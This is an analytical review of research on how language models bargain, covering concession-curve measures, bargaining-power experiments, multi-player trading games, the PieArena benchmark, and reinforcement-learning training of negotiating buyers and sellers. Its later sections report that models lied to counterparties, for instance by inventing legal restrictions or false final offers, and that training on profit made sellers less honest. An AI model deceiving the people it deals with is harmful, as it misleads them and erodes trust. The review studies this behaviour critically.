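People don't bargain as theory prescribes either, so a model that concedes too easily may still be worth using if the person it replaces would do the same. In a job-offer exercise in *PieArena*, pairs of business students at the end of a negotiation course reached deals worth 87% of the maximum joint value. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that groups of paid volunteers realised only 54% to 60% of the possible gains in a trading game. A model can therefore fall well short of equilibrium and still bargain as well as a competent person, though it may make different mistakes.

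### A curve fitted to the offers

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared people with four small OpenAI models in bargaining over the price of a house. The asking price was $240,000, the seller needed at least $225,000, and the buyer could pay at most $235,000. The human results came from data published in 2023 by Mourad Heddaya, one of the paper's researchers, and others. Each model bargained with itself 100 times, and the researchers tested both free conversation and exchanges of numbers alone.

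To compare how people and models concede, they fitted an S-shaped curve to each side's offers:

offer in round x = d + b × tanh(ax − c)

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so the offers move from one side of d to the other. The parameter b is half the total movement, a sets the pace, and c sets the timing. Suppose two sellers both come down from about $240,000 to $230,000 in six rounds. One has a = −1 and b = $5,000, and the other has a = −0.25 and b = $9,000.

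| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden seller | $239,900 | $239,500 | $237,300 | $232,700 | $230,500 | $230,100 |
| Steady seller | $240,000 | $238,200 | $236,100 | $233,900 | $231,800 | $230,000 |

The curve's slope changes fastest at two points, which lie 1.32/|a| rounds apart, and the steepest conceding happens between them. (The derivation printed in the paper uses a condition that would give 1.76, but 1.32 is the correct figure.) The Concession-Rigidity Index is the share of the negotiation that falls outside this window:

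index = 1 − 1.32 / (|a| × number of rounds)

The sudden seller scores 1 − 1.32/6, or 0.78, and the steady seller scores 0.12. The second measure, burstiness, captures the peak rate of concession. At its steepest, the curve falls by |a| × b per round, which is $5,000 for the sudden seller and $2,250 for the steady one. Shah and colleagues rescale a and b to run from 0 to 1 across all the negotiations before multiplying them. If |a| ranged from 0 to 2 and b from 0 to $20,000, the sudden seller's burstiness would be 0.5 × 0.25, or 0.125, and the steady seller's would be 0.056. A single extreme negotiation can widen these ranges and change everyone's score.

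Neither measure reflects how much a negotiator concedes, since both sellers end at the same price. "Rigidity" is also a misleading name, because a seller who holds out for two rounds and then gives in gets a high score. Elsewhere the paper describes the index as the share of turns in which a negotiator refuses to concede, which is a different quantity.

These are the results for free conversation:

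| | Median price | Burstiness, buyer | Burstiness, seller | Rigidity, buyer | Rigidity, seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | $228,500 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | $225,000 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.74 |

People typically settled at the midpoint of the bargaining zone, while two of the models settled at the lowest price the seller would accept, which gives the buyer the whole surplus. When offers were only numbers, with no conversation, no median price changed by more than $500, so conversation had little effect on the price.

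Shah and colleagues criticise the model buyers for opening at $225,000, which they interpret as a failure to assert value or to infer how much room there was to negotiate. But no buyer could get a price below the seller's limit, and the buyer prompts printed in the paper, which come from a later experiment, name $225,000 as the target. It was the sellers who bargained poorly, as several models disclosed their limit early in that role, against their instructions.

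The two measures do not detect this failure. As a seller, GPT-4o-mini had the same burstiness as people and a slightly higher rigidity score, yet it typically sold at its limit and gained nothing. The curve fits are also fragile because negotiations lasted only five or six turns on average. Each four-parameter curve is therefore fitted to about six offers at most, or about three if a turn means one side's message.

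### Six changes in bargaining power

Shah and colleagues then gave the models stronger or weaker positions by changing each side's alternatives and time pressure. A strong buyer had several similar houses to choose from and was in no hurry. A weak buyer had recently had children, had no other house in view, and had a wife who wanted to move as soon as possible. The limits stayed at $225,000 and $235,000. Because the prompts put no figure on the cost of delay, theory can predict the direction of the price change but not the exact price. A strong seller or a weak buyer should raise the price, and a strong buyer or a weak seller should lower it.

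The table shows median prices when the prompts included details of the house and of recent sales nearby.

| Situation | Expected effect on price | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong seller | Higher | $235,000 | $232,500 | $225,000 | $226,300 |
| Weak buyer | Higher | $235,000 | $233,800 | $225,000 | $233,800 |
| Strong buyer | Lower | $235,000 | $230,000 | $225,000 | $235,000 |
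| Weak seller | Lower | $235,000 | $232,500 | $225,000 | $235,000 |
| Both weak | Unclear | $235,000 | $233,800 | $225,000 | $225,000 |
| Both strong | Unclear | $233,800 | $230,000 | $225,000 | $225,000 |

Two of the models hardly reacted to shifts in power. GPT-4.1 mini moved slightly in the expected direction, while o4-mini moved the wrong way. o4-mini's buyers typically paid their full limit when they had good alternatives, and its sellers got much more when desperate than when strong. Leaving out the property details lowered GPT-4.1 mini's price to $225,000 in every situation, a bigger change than any shift in power produced.

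The concession measures were no more consistent. With the property details, GPT-4.1 nano's rigidity was 0.71 when it was strong and 0.54 when it was weak. Without them, the pattern reversed, and its rigidity was 0.24 when it was strong and 0.74 when it was weak.

These models evidently failed to use their bargaining power, but the experiment can't show that people would have done better. The paper contrasts the models with humans who "smoothly adapt," yet it reports human results only for the original sale, in which nobody's position changed.

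### A trading game for three

Qian and colleagues had people, language models and a purpose-built program play the same games. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. Everyone values a green chip at $0.50, but each player has private values for the other colours, drawn at random between $0.10 and $1.00. Players cannot talk. They take turns offering chips of one colour for chips of another, making nine proposals in all. If both other players accept an offer, the trade goes to one of them at random.

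The researchers recruited 216 people in the United States through the website Prolific and paid them their gains from one of two games, plus $4. They then replayed the games with the same starting values, using groups made up entirely of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro or the program. For each game, they calculated the largest total gain possible without leaving any player worse off. With three colours, the groups reached these shares of it:

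| Group | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|
| Bayesian program | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 62% |
| People | 59% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% |

The gap between GPT-4o and people could be due to chance, but they traded differently. People tended to ask for about as many chips as they offered, while GPT-4o often offered more than it asked for, sometimes as many as five chips for one. Other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted these offers. Many of GPT-4o's proposals would have gained it almost nothing, and some would have lost it money. People also proposed losing trades, but less often, and their screen showed what each trade would be worth to them.

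Qian and colleagues interpret the people's even exchanges as a sign of fairness norms, which is surprising among anonymous strangers with no reputation to protect. However, trading equal numbers of chips doesn't mean equal gains, because the chips are worth different amounts to different players. Trading one for one is also an easy rule to follow. The researchers acknowledge this possibility and note that people reported no more mental effort in games with more colours.

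The program is called Bayesian because it keeps a probability for every set of values the others might have and updates it after each acceptance or refusal. It proposes the trade with the highest expected gain, assuming that others accept anything that benefits them. Suppose a player values red chips at $0.30 and wants to swap them for green ones. Before anyone has traded, the prospects are as follows:

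| Proposal | Gain if accepted | Chance that someone accepts | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 red for 7 green | $0.50 | 92% | $0.46 |
| 10 red for 10 green | $2.00 | 80% | $1.60 |
| 8 red for 10 green | $2.60 | 66% | $1.72 |
| 6 red for 10 green | $3.20 | 34% | $1.08 |

In the best of these offers, the proposer asks for more chips than they give, and both other players refuse it a third of the time. The even exchange that humans usually propose has an expected gain only $0.12 lower in this case. The generous offer, which resembles GPT-4o's, reduces the expected gain by almost three quarters.

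This explains why one player should bargain hard, but the study measures the whole group's gains, and a higher price alone only moves money between players. Hard bargaining probably helps the group by directing chips to the player who values them most. Suppose the other two players value red chips at $0.40 and $0.90. Both would accept the generous offer, so half the time the ten chips would go to the $0.40 player and the joint gain would be $1 instead of $6, for an average of $3.50. Only the $0.90 player would accept the eight-chip offer, which gives a joint gain of $4.80.

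Refusing a trade also had little downside, since it used only one turn and the other players learned something about the refusing player's values. The program never lost money on a trade, and its assumption about the other players was exactly right because they were copies of itself. People might refuse a profitable trade that they considered unfair, and Qian and colleagues doubt that the program would do as well in real negotiations.

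The researchers also checked whether a better opportunity came after each decision. GPT-4o often accepted early trades that used up chips it needed for better ones later. This is a judgement in hindsight, and taking a certain gain over an unknown one is not necessarily a mistake.

GPT-4o's generosity did little harm in these games because it traded with copies of itself, so what one copy gave away, another received. GPT-4o would probably lose far more against the Bayesian program or a greedy person. The study did not test this because no group mixed people, models and programs.

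### GPT-5 against business students

*PieArena* had people negotiate against a model. It used cases adapted from negotiation courses for business students and allowed up to six rounds of conversation. Each side's score is its gain over what it would get by walking away.

In some conditions, the model also had scaffolding, software that guides it through extra steps. Before each message, it wrote one private note on the offers so far and the other side's likely priorities, and another with a plan for the round. In one example, a recruiter offered a $40,000 signing bonus and later cut it to $25,000. The model's notes recorded the earlier offer, and its next message asked the recruiter to restore the $40,000 bonus. The scaffolding supports goal consistency by carrying important facts from one turn to the next.

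In the Main Street case, students negotiated the sale of a property to GPT-5, with $200,000 of surplus to divide. The researchers analysed 68 completed deals, balanced by who spoke first and whether GPT-5 had scaffolding. GPT-5 took 58% of the surplus without scaffolding and 62% with it. Its share was significantly larger than the students' in both conditions, but the difference between the conditions could easily be due to chance.

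Some of GPT-5's lead may come from its role, because GPT-5 was always the buyer and the students were always the sellers. Students did not play this case against each other in the study, so there is no measure of how much of the surplus a human buyer would have taken.

The Hire Talent case is a fairer comparison because students played both recruiter and candidate. It covered seven issues, and GPT-5 always had scaffolding. The students had just received extra teaching on trading concessions. In 40 balanced deals, the students took 53.8% of the surplus on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 44.5% to 62.9%. That interval is compatible with a small lead for GPT-5 or a large one for the students, so the result doesn't establish that the two are equally good.

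The students had incentives to try, including individual feedback and a lottery with cash prizes. But of the 64 students in the Main Street study who described their experience, only four had negotiated frequently or professionally. Beating them is an achievement, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 negotiates as well as a professional buyer.

In a third case, SnyderMed, 23 pairs of students negotiated a job offer with each other, and each of 13 models negotiated it with itself 20 times. The table shows the share of the maximum joint surplus that completed deals created, with the number of valid deals in brackets.

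| | Without scaffolding | With scaffolding |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0% (19) | 97.0% (19) |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4% (19) | 94.1% (18) |
| Students | 87.4% (23) | – |
| Grok 3 | 85.4% (19) | 96.2% (15) |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.5% (18) | 89.5% (16) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% (19) | 90.3% (20) |
| o4-mini, high reasoning | 78.0% (19) | 86.0% (20) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% (20) | 86.0% (12) |

Without scaffolding, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 did significantly better than the students, and six of the 13 models did significantly worse. With scaffolding, none did significantly worse. The researchers conclude that scaffolding improves the performance of weaker models.

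Fewer models improve when failed negotiations count as zero. Claude Opus 4.5's average still rises from 76% to 90%, but Grok 3's falls from 81% to 72% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 75% to 52%, because both completed fewer valid deals. Some of these failures may be mismatches in the final paperwork, since a deal counted only if both sides recorded identical terms, but even a mismatch would leave an owner without a contract.

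### Honesty, arithmetic and limits

PieArena also measured how often models lied when negotiating with one another. A judge model compared each message with the private instructions and counted false statements of fact. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.40 lies per message, GPT-5.2 0.34, GPT-5 0.23 and Grok 4 0.11. Some lies were ordinary bluffs, as when a model playing a homeowner said that $9,500 was "truly my max" when its limit was $17,000. Other lies were inventions. Gemini 3 Pro, playing a recruiter, claimed that its lawyers prohibited a job rotation that the instructions allowed.

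In multi-issue deals, each extra lie per message was associated with a gain of only 3.2 percentage points in surplus share. Gemini 3 Pro told about one more lie every three messages than Grok 3 mini, the least deceptive model, which corresponds to a gain of roughly one point. The researchers didn't vary honesty experimentally, so even this small gain may have another cause.

The table of lie rates covers only models, so it doesn't show whether the students were more honest. Shah and colleagues offer a narrow comparison. In their house sale, o4-mini invented an alternative offer 7% of the time and people did so 3%, according to GPT-4.1's labels.

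The models differed even more in arithmetic. At the end of each multi-issue negotiation, they had to state what the deal was worth to them. GPT-5.2 was always right and GPT-5 almost always, but Grok 3 was right 15% of the time and GPT-4.1 only 5%. A negotiator that can't value a finished deal will probably struggle to compare offers or to tell whether one falls below its limit.

Most models nevertheless accepted very few deals that were worse than walking away. Without scaffolding, about 3% of GPT-4.1's multi-issue deals were this bad, compared with about 10% with scaffolding. The notes that helped it create more joint value in SnyderMed apparently made it worse at protecting its own minimum. The researchers suggest that the extra text overloads weaker models, which would also explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5's arithmetic accuracy fell from 80% to 57%.

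Following format instructions was a separate skill from bargaining. Without scaffolding, Claude Opus 4.5 formatted its final answer correctly only 68% of the time, but it still took 54% of the surplus on average against other models. The formatting errors were often explanations added to an otherwise correct contract. A company could fix these errors with a few lines of software, whereas a deal below the owner's limit costs the owner money.

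### Whether better models bargain better

Shah and colleagues conclude that the ability to negotiate "does not improve with better models." *PieArena* seems to contradict this, since the models it tested ranged from well below the student baseline to well above it. Most of the conflict arises because the two studies tested different models and defined good bargaining differently.

Shah and colleagues tested four small, cheap models, including GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest of its family. Without a full-sized model, the study can't show how results change as models improve. One of the four, o4-mini, is the only model that all three studies tested, and it did poorly in the other two as well. Qian and colleagues left it out of their main comparison because it couldn't reliably propose valid trades. In SnyderMed, it created significantly less joint value than the students, even with high reasoning.

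The two studies also judge bargaining by different standards. Shah and colleagues treat the human midpoint as the measure of good bargaining, and GPT-4.1 nano was the best of their models by that measure. But in the sale of one house, the price only divides the surplus. When GPT-4.1 mini sells to itself at $225,000, its buyer has done perfectly and its seller has failed, so the price is weak evidence of the model's overall skill. GPT-5's 58% share against the students would count as a departure from the midpoint, although it is what the person GPT-5 bargains for would want.

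Scaffolding explains less than one might expect. The models in the house sale had none, but neither did GPT-5 when it beat the students in Main Street and exceeded their joint value in SnyderMed. Scaffolding could still determine whether a weaker model such as Claude Opus 4.5 falls below the human baseline.

A newer or generally stronger model is not always the better bargainer. GPT-5.2 made no arithmetic errors, but it averaged 50% of the surplus against other models, compared with 58% for the older GPT-5. *PieArena* doesn't overturn all of the house-sale study's findings. In that study, o4-mini failed to demand more when it had a good alternative. *PieArena* can't establish whether GPT-5 would, because it didn't vary the strength of a negotiator's position while keeping the rest of the case the same.

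## Experiments that train models to bargain

Comparing finished models can show which one bargains better, but seldom why, because the models differ in size, data and training. Experiments that train a single model come closer to finding causes. Researchers reward the model for something new and see which of its failures disappear. If a model playing the buyer stops overspending once it loses points for it, the overspending was not a fixed limit of that model. This still doesn't prove that the model's earlier training caused the overspending, because practice alone might have fixed it.

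### The agreeableness hypothesis

A common explanation for weak bargaining is that models are too agreeable. After a model has learned to predict text, companies usually train it further to give answers that people rate highly, and people tend to prefer polite, cooperative answers. The hypothesis is that a model trained to please the person it talks to will also give way to a counterparty who wants its money. Liu and colleagues make this argument in their study of a seller with several buyers. Bergemann and colleagues instead blame the earlier training on text prediction, which they say rewards "fluency and agreeableness."

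Both papers rest this claim on other people's research. Liu and colleagues cite work on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, but that work concerns users rather than bargaining counterparties. Neither team tested the claim directly, which would mean taking two copies of a model that has not yet been trained on ratings, training only one of them on ratings, and having both bargain under the same instructions.

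The hypothesis also doesn't explain every failure. An agreeable negotiator should close too many deals, but in TERMS-Bench, GPT-4o-mini walked away from nearly half of the negotiations where a deal was possible.

### How a model learns from a negotiation

Bergemann and colleagues trained two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, in two stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. The researchers had DeepSeek-R1 negotiate against itself in the Yale simulator, filtered the transcripts, and split each one into one training example per turn. In the example for the fourth turn, the model receives the instructions and the first three turns, and training makes it more likely to produce the recorded fourth turn. The model gets no information about whether that move led to a good result.

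The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model bargains and learns from its own results. The method, group relative policy optimization, works like this:

1. The model negotiates over the same item, with the same limits, eight times against GPT-4.1. The results differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.
2. A program calculates a reward for each negotiation.
3. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the negotiation's relative advantage.
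4. Training makes the text of above-average negotiations more likely and the text of below-average ones less likely. Every word in a negotiation gets the same credit, so a blunder in a profitable negotiation is reinforced too.
5. A cap limits each adjustment, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting far from its imitation-trained version.

The Yale reward gave up to 1.5 points for valid commands and consistent offers, plus the model's surplus share, which could add up to 1 point. Here is an invented group of four negotiations, in which the bicycle seller with a $60 limit faces the same $100 buyer each time and always earns the full 1.5 points for form:

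| Invented outcome | Points for surplus | Total reward | Relative advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells at $92 | 0.8 | 2.3 | +1.51 |
| Sells at $76 | 0.4 | 1.9 | +0.30 |
| Walks away | 0 | 1.5 | −0.90 |
| Sells at $55 | 0 | 1.5 | −0.90 |

The average reward is 1.8, so training would push the model strongly towards the first negotiation and slightly towards the second. It would push equally hard against the last two, although the seller lost $5 in one and nothing in the other, because the reward counts negative surplus as zero and so treats selling at a loss the same as leaving.

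Walking away was a mistake here, because this buyer could pay $100. If the buyer's limit were $50, walking away would be right but would still earn zero points for surplus, the same as selling at $50. If all four attempts also scored the same on form, every relative advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the case. The points for consistency don't distinguish the two decisions either, because they penalise a seller who accepts less than an offer she has already refused, but not one who accepts $50 as the best offer so far.

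### Holding out and closing at Yale

The two stages had opposite effects. These figures are for negotiations against GPT-4.1:

| Measure | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus share, 8B buyer | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| Deal rate in feasible cases, 14B seller | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
| Losing deals in no-deal cases, 8B seller | 4.0% | 0.5% | 4.0% |

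Imitation roughly doubled the surplus share in most conditions but usually lowered the deal rate. Reinforcement learning then restored the deal rate but lost the extra surplus. The exception was the 8B buyer, which closed more deals after imitation, going from 53.5% of feasible negotiations to 69.8%. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that this model was so weak that it needed to gain basic competence first.

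They trace the reversal to the reward. The model can earn points for surplus only when it closes a deal, so it learns to close. This explanation fits the 14B seller. After imitation training, it closed about half of its feasible negotiations, and sellers at that stage averaged at most 68% of the surplus in any price group, so it earned no more than about 0.34 points per negotiation. After reinforcement learning, it earned about 0.40 by closing nearly twice as many deals at lower prices.

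The explanation fails for the 8B buyer. After imitation, it earned 0.698 × 0.408, or about 0.28 points per feasible negotiation. After reinforcement learning, its surplus share was 20.4%, so it could not have earned more than about 0.20 even if it had closed every deal. The surplus part of the reward was therefore higher for the behaviour that reinforcement learning removed. The model may have gained enough points for form to make up for this, or the training may have gone badly.

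The reward ignores losing deals, but that doesn't fully explain why the smaller model made them either. The 14B seller learned from the same reward and never made a losing deal in more than 0.25% of no-deal cases, so the smaller model must have had some other tendency to make them.

The imitation result is some evidence against the agreeableness hypothesis. The untrained Qwen3 models were soft bargainers, and they learned to hold out from transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 bargaining under the Yale instructions. DeepSeek-R1 is also a general-purpose model, but whatever made the Qwen3 models soft did not stop it from bargaining harder.

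### A buyer trained on its own savings

Bergemann and colleagues recommend an explicit penalty for breaking the limit. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (April 2026) used one. Its researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as a buyer on 802 of the Amazon products that Xia and colleagues had collected, without giving it demonstrations to imitate. The seller was an untrained copy of the same model, and the software blocked it from selling below cost.

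The reward is the buyer's score from Xia and colleagues, limited to between −1 and 1. If the bicycle buyer with a $100 budget pays $70 to the seller whose cost is $60, he earns 0.75. Walking away earns zero. Proposing $105 ends the negotiation and loses him a full point, whether or not the seller would have accepted. The reward therefore enforces goal consistency in offers as well as in final prices. Limiting the score also keeps a few products with narrow margins from dominating the total, as they could in the original test.

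The researchers describe four phases of learning over 60 rounds of training, each with 512 negotiations:

- In rounds 0 to 12, the buyer stopped opening near its budget, and its first bids fell steeply. It also almost stopped bidding over budget.
- In rounds 12 to 20, the bids were so low that sellers refused them, and the deal rate reached its lowest point.
- In rounds 20 to 30, the buyer opened slightly higher and deals recovered.
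- In rounds 30 to 60, its first bids fell again, but this time the deal rate held at about 90%.

They attribute the last phase to "advanced persuasion," but didn't test whether the persuasive language affected the outcome. Results with the OG-Narrator formula had already shown that low, rising bids can be enough against a weak seller. Their own example fits that reading. The buyer had $56 for a cologne that had cost the seller $23.24, and it opened at $10. The seller replied that it couldn't go below $30, and two bids later they settled at that price. The seller had thus revealed the final price in response to the low opening bid, before any persuasion took place. The untrained model had opened at $50 for the same product, announced its $56 budget and paid all of it.

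On 128 new products, the trained buyer closed 92% of feasible negotiations and captured 84% of the surplus in them. Its average reward was 0.766, compared with 0.402 for GPT-5.4 with high reasoning, 0.342 for Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters, and 0.324 for DeepSeek V3.1 in thinking mode. The researchers conclude that this kind of training matters far more than size. But the trained buyer had already faced the same seller model in about 30,000 practice negotiations, while the other buyers had no practice.

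Bargaining with other sellers was a harder test. The table shows average rewards, and its last column shows how often the untrained model bid over its budget.

| Seller | Trained buyer | GPT-5.4, high reasoning | Untrained buyer | Untrained buyer over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar model, neutral | 0.766 | 0.402 | 0.013 | 10.4% |
| Familiar model, begging | 0.695 | 0.380 | −0.017 | 7.8% |
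| Familiar model, insulting | 0.499 | 0.126 or 0.227 | −0.158 | 19.0% |
| Familiar model, unyielding | 0.117 | −0.001 or 0.026 | −0.369 | 36.7% |
| GPT-5.4, neutral | 0.408 | 0.182 | −0.274 | 32.4% |

Where there are two figures for GPT-5.4, the main text and the appendix disagree. Against insulting sellers, GPT-5.4 earned a little under half as much as the trained buyer by the higher figure, and about a quarter as much by the lower one.

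The researchers' figures hardly support their claim that general-purpose models show "artificial empathy" towards begging sellers. GPT-5.4 earned almost as much from a begging seller as from a neutral one, and the untrained Qwen3 went over budget slightly less often when the seller begged. Qwen3 went over budget most often against the unyielding seller, and nearly as often against GPT-5.4 as the seller, which had no hostile instructions but bargained harder than the familiar model. A habit of bidding higher after each refusal would produce this pattern, but kindness towards the seller would not.

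The trained buyer's overspending stayed at or below 1.2% against every seller, so the penalty worked even under pressure. GPT-5.4, which had no such training, never went over budget in these tests, so a penalty is evidently not the only way to make a model respect its limit.

### One seller, three buyers

When several people want the same bicycle, the seller also has to decide whom to bargain with. Liu and colleagues trained the same 30-billion-parameter model to do this in July 2026. The seller could send seven messages in total to three buyers, with at most three to each, and no buyer could see the other conversations. One buyer could pay 40% to 55% of the list price, another 65% to 80%, and the richest 100% to 115%. All three opened at 25% to 30% of the list price, so the first bids revealed almost nothing about their budgets. The buyers were copies of the hard-bargaining buyer from the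 April study.

For a sale, the seller's reward was the fraction of the gap between cost and list price that it captured, capped at 1. The reward was 0 if there was no sale and −1 if the seller offered or accepted a price below cost. Again the model learned in stages. In the first 12 training steps, the share of negotiations that ended with a price below cost fell from about 25% to 0.5%. By step 30, the seller was closing more deals, but near cost and with whichever buyer was ready to settle. It learned only later to hold out for high prices and find the richest buyer.

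| Seller | Average reward | Deal rate | Buyers contacted | Deals made with the richest buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3 | 0.580 | 82.8% | 2.47 | 99.5% |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 0.123 | 68.0% | 2.94 | 38.2% |
| Kimi K2.6, thinking | 0.077 | 63.8% | 2.20 | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.1, no reasoning | 0.046 | 65.3% | 1.74 | 42.9% |
| Untrained Qwen3 | −0.151 | 35.5% | 2.39 | 57.1% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that untrained frontier models fix on the highest early bid instead of exploring the market. That fits GPT-5.1 without reasoning, which often ignored at least one buyer. With high reasoning, however, GPT-5.1 contacted nearly every buyer but sold to the richest only 38% of the time. The poorest buyer often couldn't cover the cost, so a seller choosing at random between the other two would have found the richest about half the time. GPT-5.1 with high reasoning explored the market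 but failed to use what it found, like the car sellers who knew the buyer's priorities but gained nothing from them.

In a second test, the seller faced five buyers who had random budgets and could choose their own opening bids. The richest buyer made the highest opening bid in 63.7% of cases, so pursuing the highest opening bidder became a reasonable strategy. GPT-5.1 without reasoning contacted 1.11 buyers on average and sold to the richest in 69.1% of its deals, almost matching the trained seller's 70.7%. The trained seller still earned the most, 0.540 against 0.400 for GPT-5.1 with high reasoning, but its lead was more than two thirds smaller than in the first market. A large part of its advantage there came from practice on a puzzle that the other models had not practised.

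The trained model still got much higher prices than its rivals. In its completed deals, it captured 77% of the gap between cost and list price, compared with 42% for GPT-5.1 with high reasoning, but it closed 71% of negotiations, compared with 95% for GPT-5.1. The rivals made many deals at low margins, as the agreeableness hypothesis predicts. But the same pattern would also be expected from models that have never had to learn how far they can push a buyer, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

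### Training on what people prefer

Human ratings need not make a negotiator soft if people rate the bargaining itself. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), Oh, Aghazada and colleagues asked 180 people recruited online to compare pairs of negotiations between models and choose the better one. They used the answers to build MERIT, a measure of a buyer's success, and tested it on their own benchmark, AgoraBench.

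AgoraBench has nine market settings. Five involve a single product: an ordinary sale, a market where either side may deceive, a monopoly, a sale with payment by instalments, and a seller with a bad reputation. The other four are versions of these settings, excluding the ordinary sale, with several products that can substitute for one another. Every setting except the ordinary sale allows deception.

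MERIT adds three components, with weights fitted to the human choices:

MERIT = 1.01 × surplus share + 0.88 × negotiation power + 1.10 × acquisition ratio

Negotiation power is the fraction of the distance from the seller's opening price to its cost that the buyer covered. The acquisition ratio measures how closely the purchase's description matches what the buyer wanted. Suppose the seller, whose cost is $60, opens at $120, and the buyer, who would pay up to $100, gets the right bicycle for $80. The buyer's surplus share is 0.5, his negotiation power is 40/60, and his acquisition ratio is 1, so he scores 2.20 out of a possible 3.

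MERIT predicted people's choices better than profit alone, with an accuracy score of 0.80 against 0.68 (guessing gives 0.5). But it is a poor guide to rational bargaining. A buyer who pays his $100 limit gains nothing, yet he scores 1.40. Under the formula as written, he would still score 1.33 for paying $105, because the surplus component can't fall below zero and he gets credit for buying the right bicycle and bringing the price down. Like the Yale reward, MERIT has no specific penalty for breaking a limit.

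Oh and colleagues first used MERIT in prompts, without changing the model. Before each move, the buyer estimated the seller's cost, then calculated its surplus share and negotiation power. Six recent models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, raised their average score in single-product sales from 1.58 to 1.75. Their deal rate barely changed, so the improvement came from better terms. However, the prompt explained how the models would be scored, which gave them an advantage over models with ordinary instructions. With GPT-5.1, OG-Narrator's bids got better terms per deal but closed only half of the single-product sales.

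The researchers also fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, on the negotiations that people had preferred. Its score rose from 0.99 to 1.46 in markets with several products, but only from 1.325 to 1.332 in markets with a single product, which the training examples did not include. Most of the gain came from closing more deals, with the deal rate rising from 65% to 93%. If failed talks count as zero, as seems likely from the published scores, the average score per completed deal rose only from 1.51 to 1.57. Training on human preference made this buyer more likely to agree but hardly changed the terms it got. This mildly supports the agreeableness hypothesis, although a buyer that fails to close a third of its negotiations does need to agree more often.

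### New opponents

A model that has learned to exploit one opponent may lose its advantage against another, and the evidence on this is mixed so far. In the Yale study, the gains from imitation persisted against o3-mini, which appeared in neither stage of training. On the cheapest fifth of items, the 8B buyer's share against o3-mini rose from 1.8% to 31.5%. The buyer from the April study kept a clear lead against GPT-5.4, but its deal rate fell from 92% to 75%.

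In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) mainly studied how the gain from training varies with a model's size, but they tested every model against buyers it hadn't faced in training. They trained four sizes of Google's Gemma 4, from 2.3 to 31 billion parameters, to negotiate as sellers over contracts with seven to ten terms, using GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini as buyers. The test buyers were GPT-5.6-Terra, from the same model family as the training buyers, and Claude Sonnet 5, from a different family. Each seller played 1,152 test negotiations and was scored by its payoff on a scale from 0 to 1, or −0.3 if there was no deal.

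With the same settings for every size, the gain from training was 0.001 for the smallest model, 0.023 for the next, then 0.063 and 0.078. When the researchers tripled the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, the second-smallest model gained 0.089, the most of all. A small model's low gain may therefore reflect the training settings rather than an inability to learn to bargain. Such settings may also partly explain the Yale team's disappointing results with reinforcement learning.

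At ten times the original rate, the smallest model appeared to gain 0.050. However, it scored 0.175 higher against GPT-5.6-Terra than against Claude Sonnet 5, a gap at least twice as large as for the other sellers of that size. Most of its messages also included fragments of computer code that the buyer could see. Averaging over both buyers, or testing against the GPT model alone, would not have shown how narrow the improvement was.

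Used cars, a kind of product the researchers had kept out of the training, were harder still. Only two of the eight sellers trained at the two lower rates clearly improved at selling them. Each seller was tested on 128 car negotiations, which could easily have missed a modest gain, so the other six may still have learned something transferable.

The larger sellers also learned mainly to take more of the existing surplus. At the original learning rate, the buyer lost about nine tenths of what the two largest models gained, and the total value of the contracts barely changed. At triple that rate, the buyer's loss was about half of the gain, so the sellers also created some value. After training, these sellers usually opened by proposing most of the contract's terms, which may have worked as an anchor. Tabacof and Joglekar didn't test this explanation, and the model with the largest gain rarely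 opened that way.

If a model is trained only to take surplus from the other side, much of the benefit will disappear once the other side is trained the same way. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a buyer and a seller together, and the pair ended up with less total surplus than before training.

### What a reward for surplus does to honesty

None of these rewards penalises lying. In the April study, the buyer bid $30 for the cologne and said, "I can go no higher," although it had $56 to spend. In the multi-buyer study, the trained seller told one buyer that it could not accept less than the $34.99 list price for a stroller accessory, then sold it to that buyer for $32.50. The accessory had cost the seller $18.75. Neither study measured honesty before and after training, so these transcripts show only that the rewarded strategies included false claims. Miceli-Barone and colleagues did measure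 the change in honesty, and found that training for profit produced better deals but made sellers less honest.

The untrained buyer truthfully disclosed its $56 budget and lost the entire surplus as a result. A buyer can keep its budget private without lying, for instance by bidding $30 and not calling it a final offer. The April study did not compare this approach with lying, so it is unknown whether it would have earned less.

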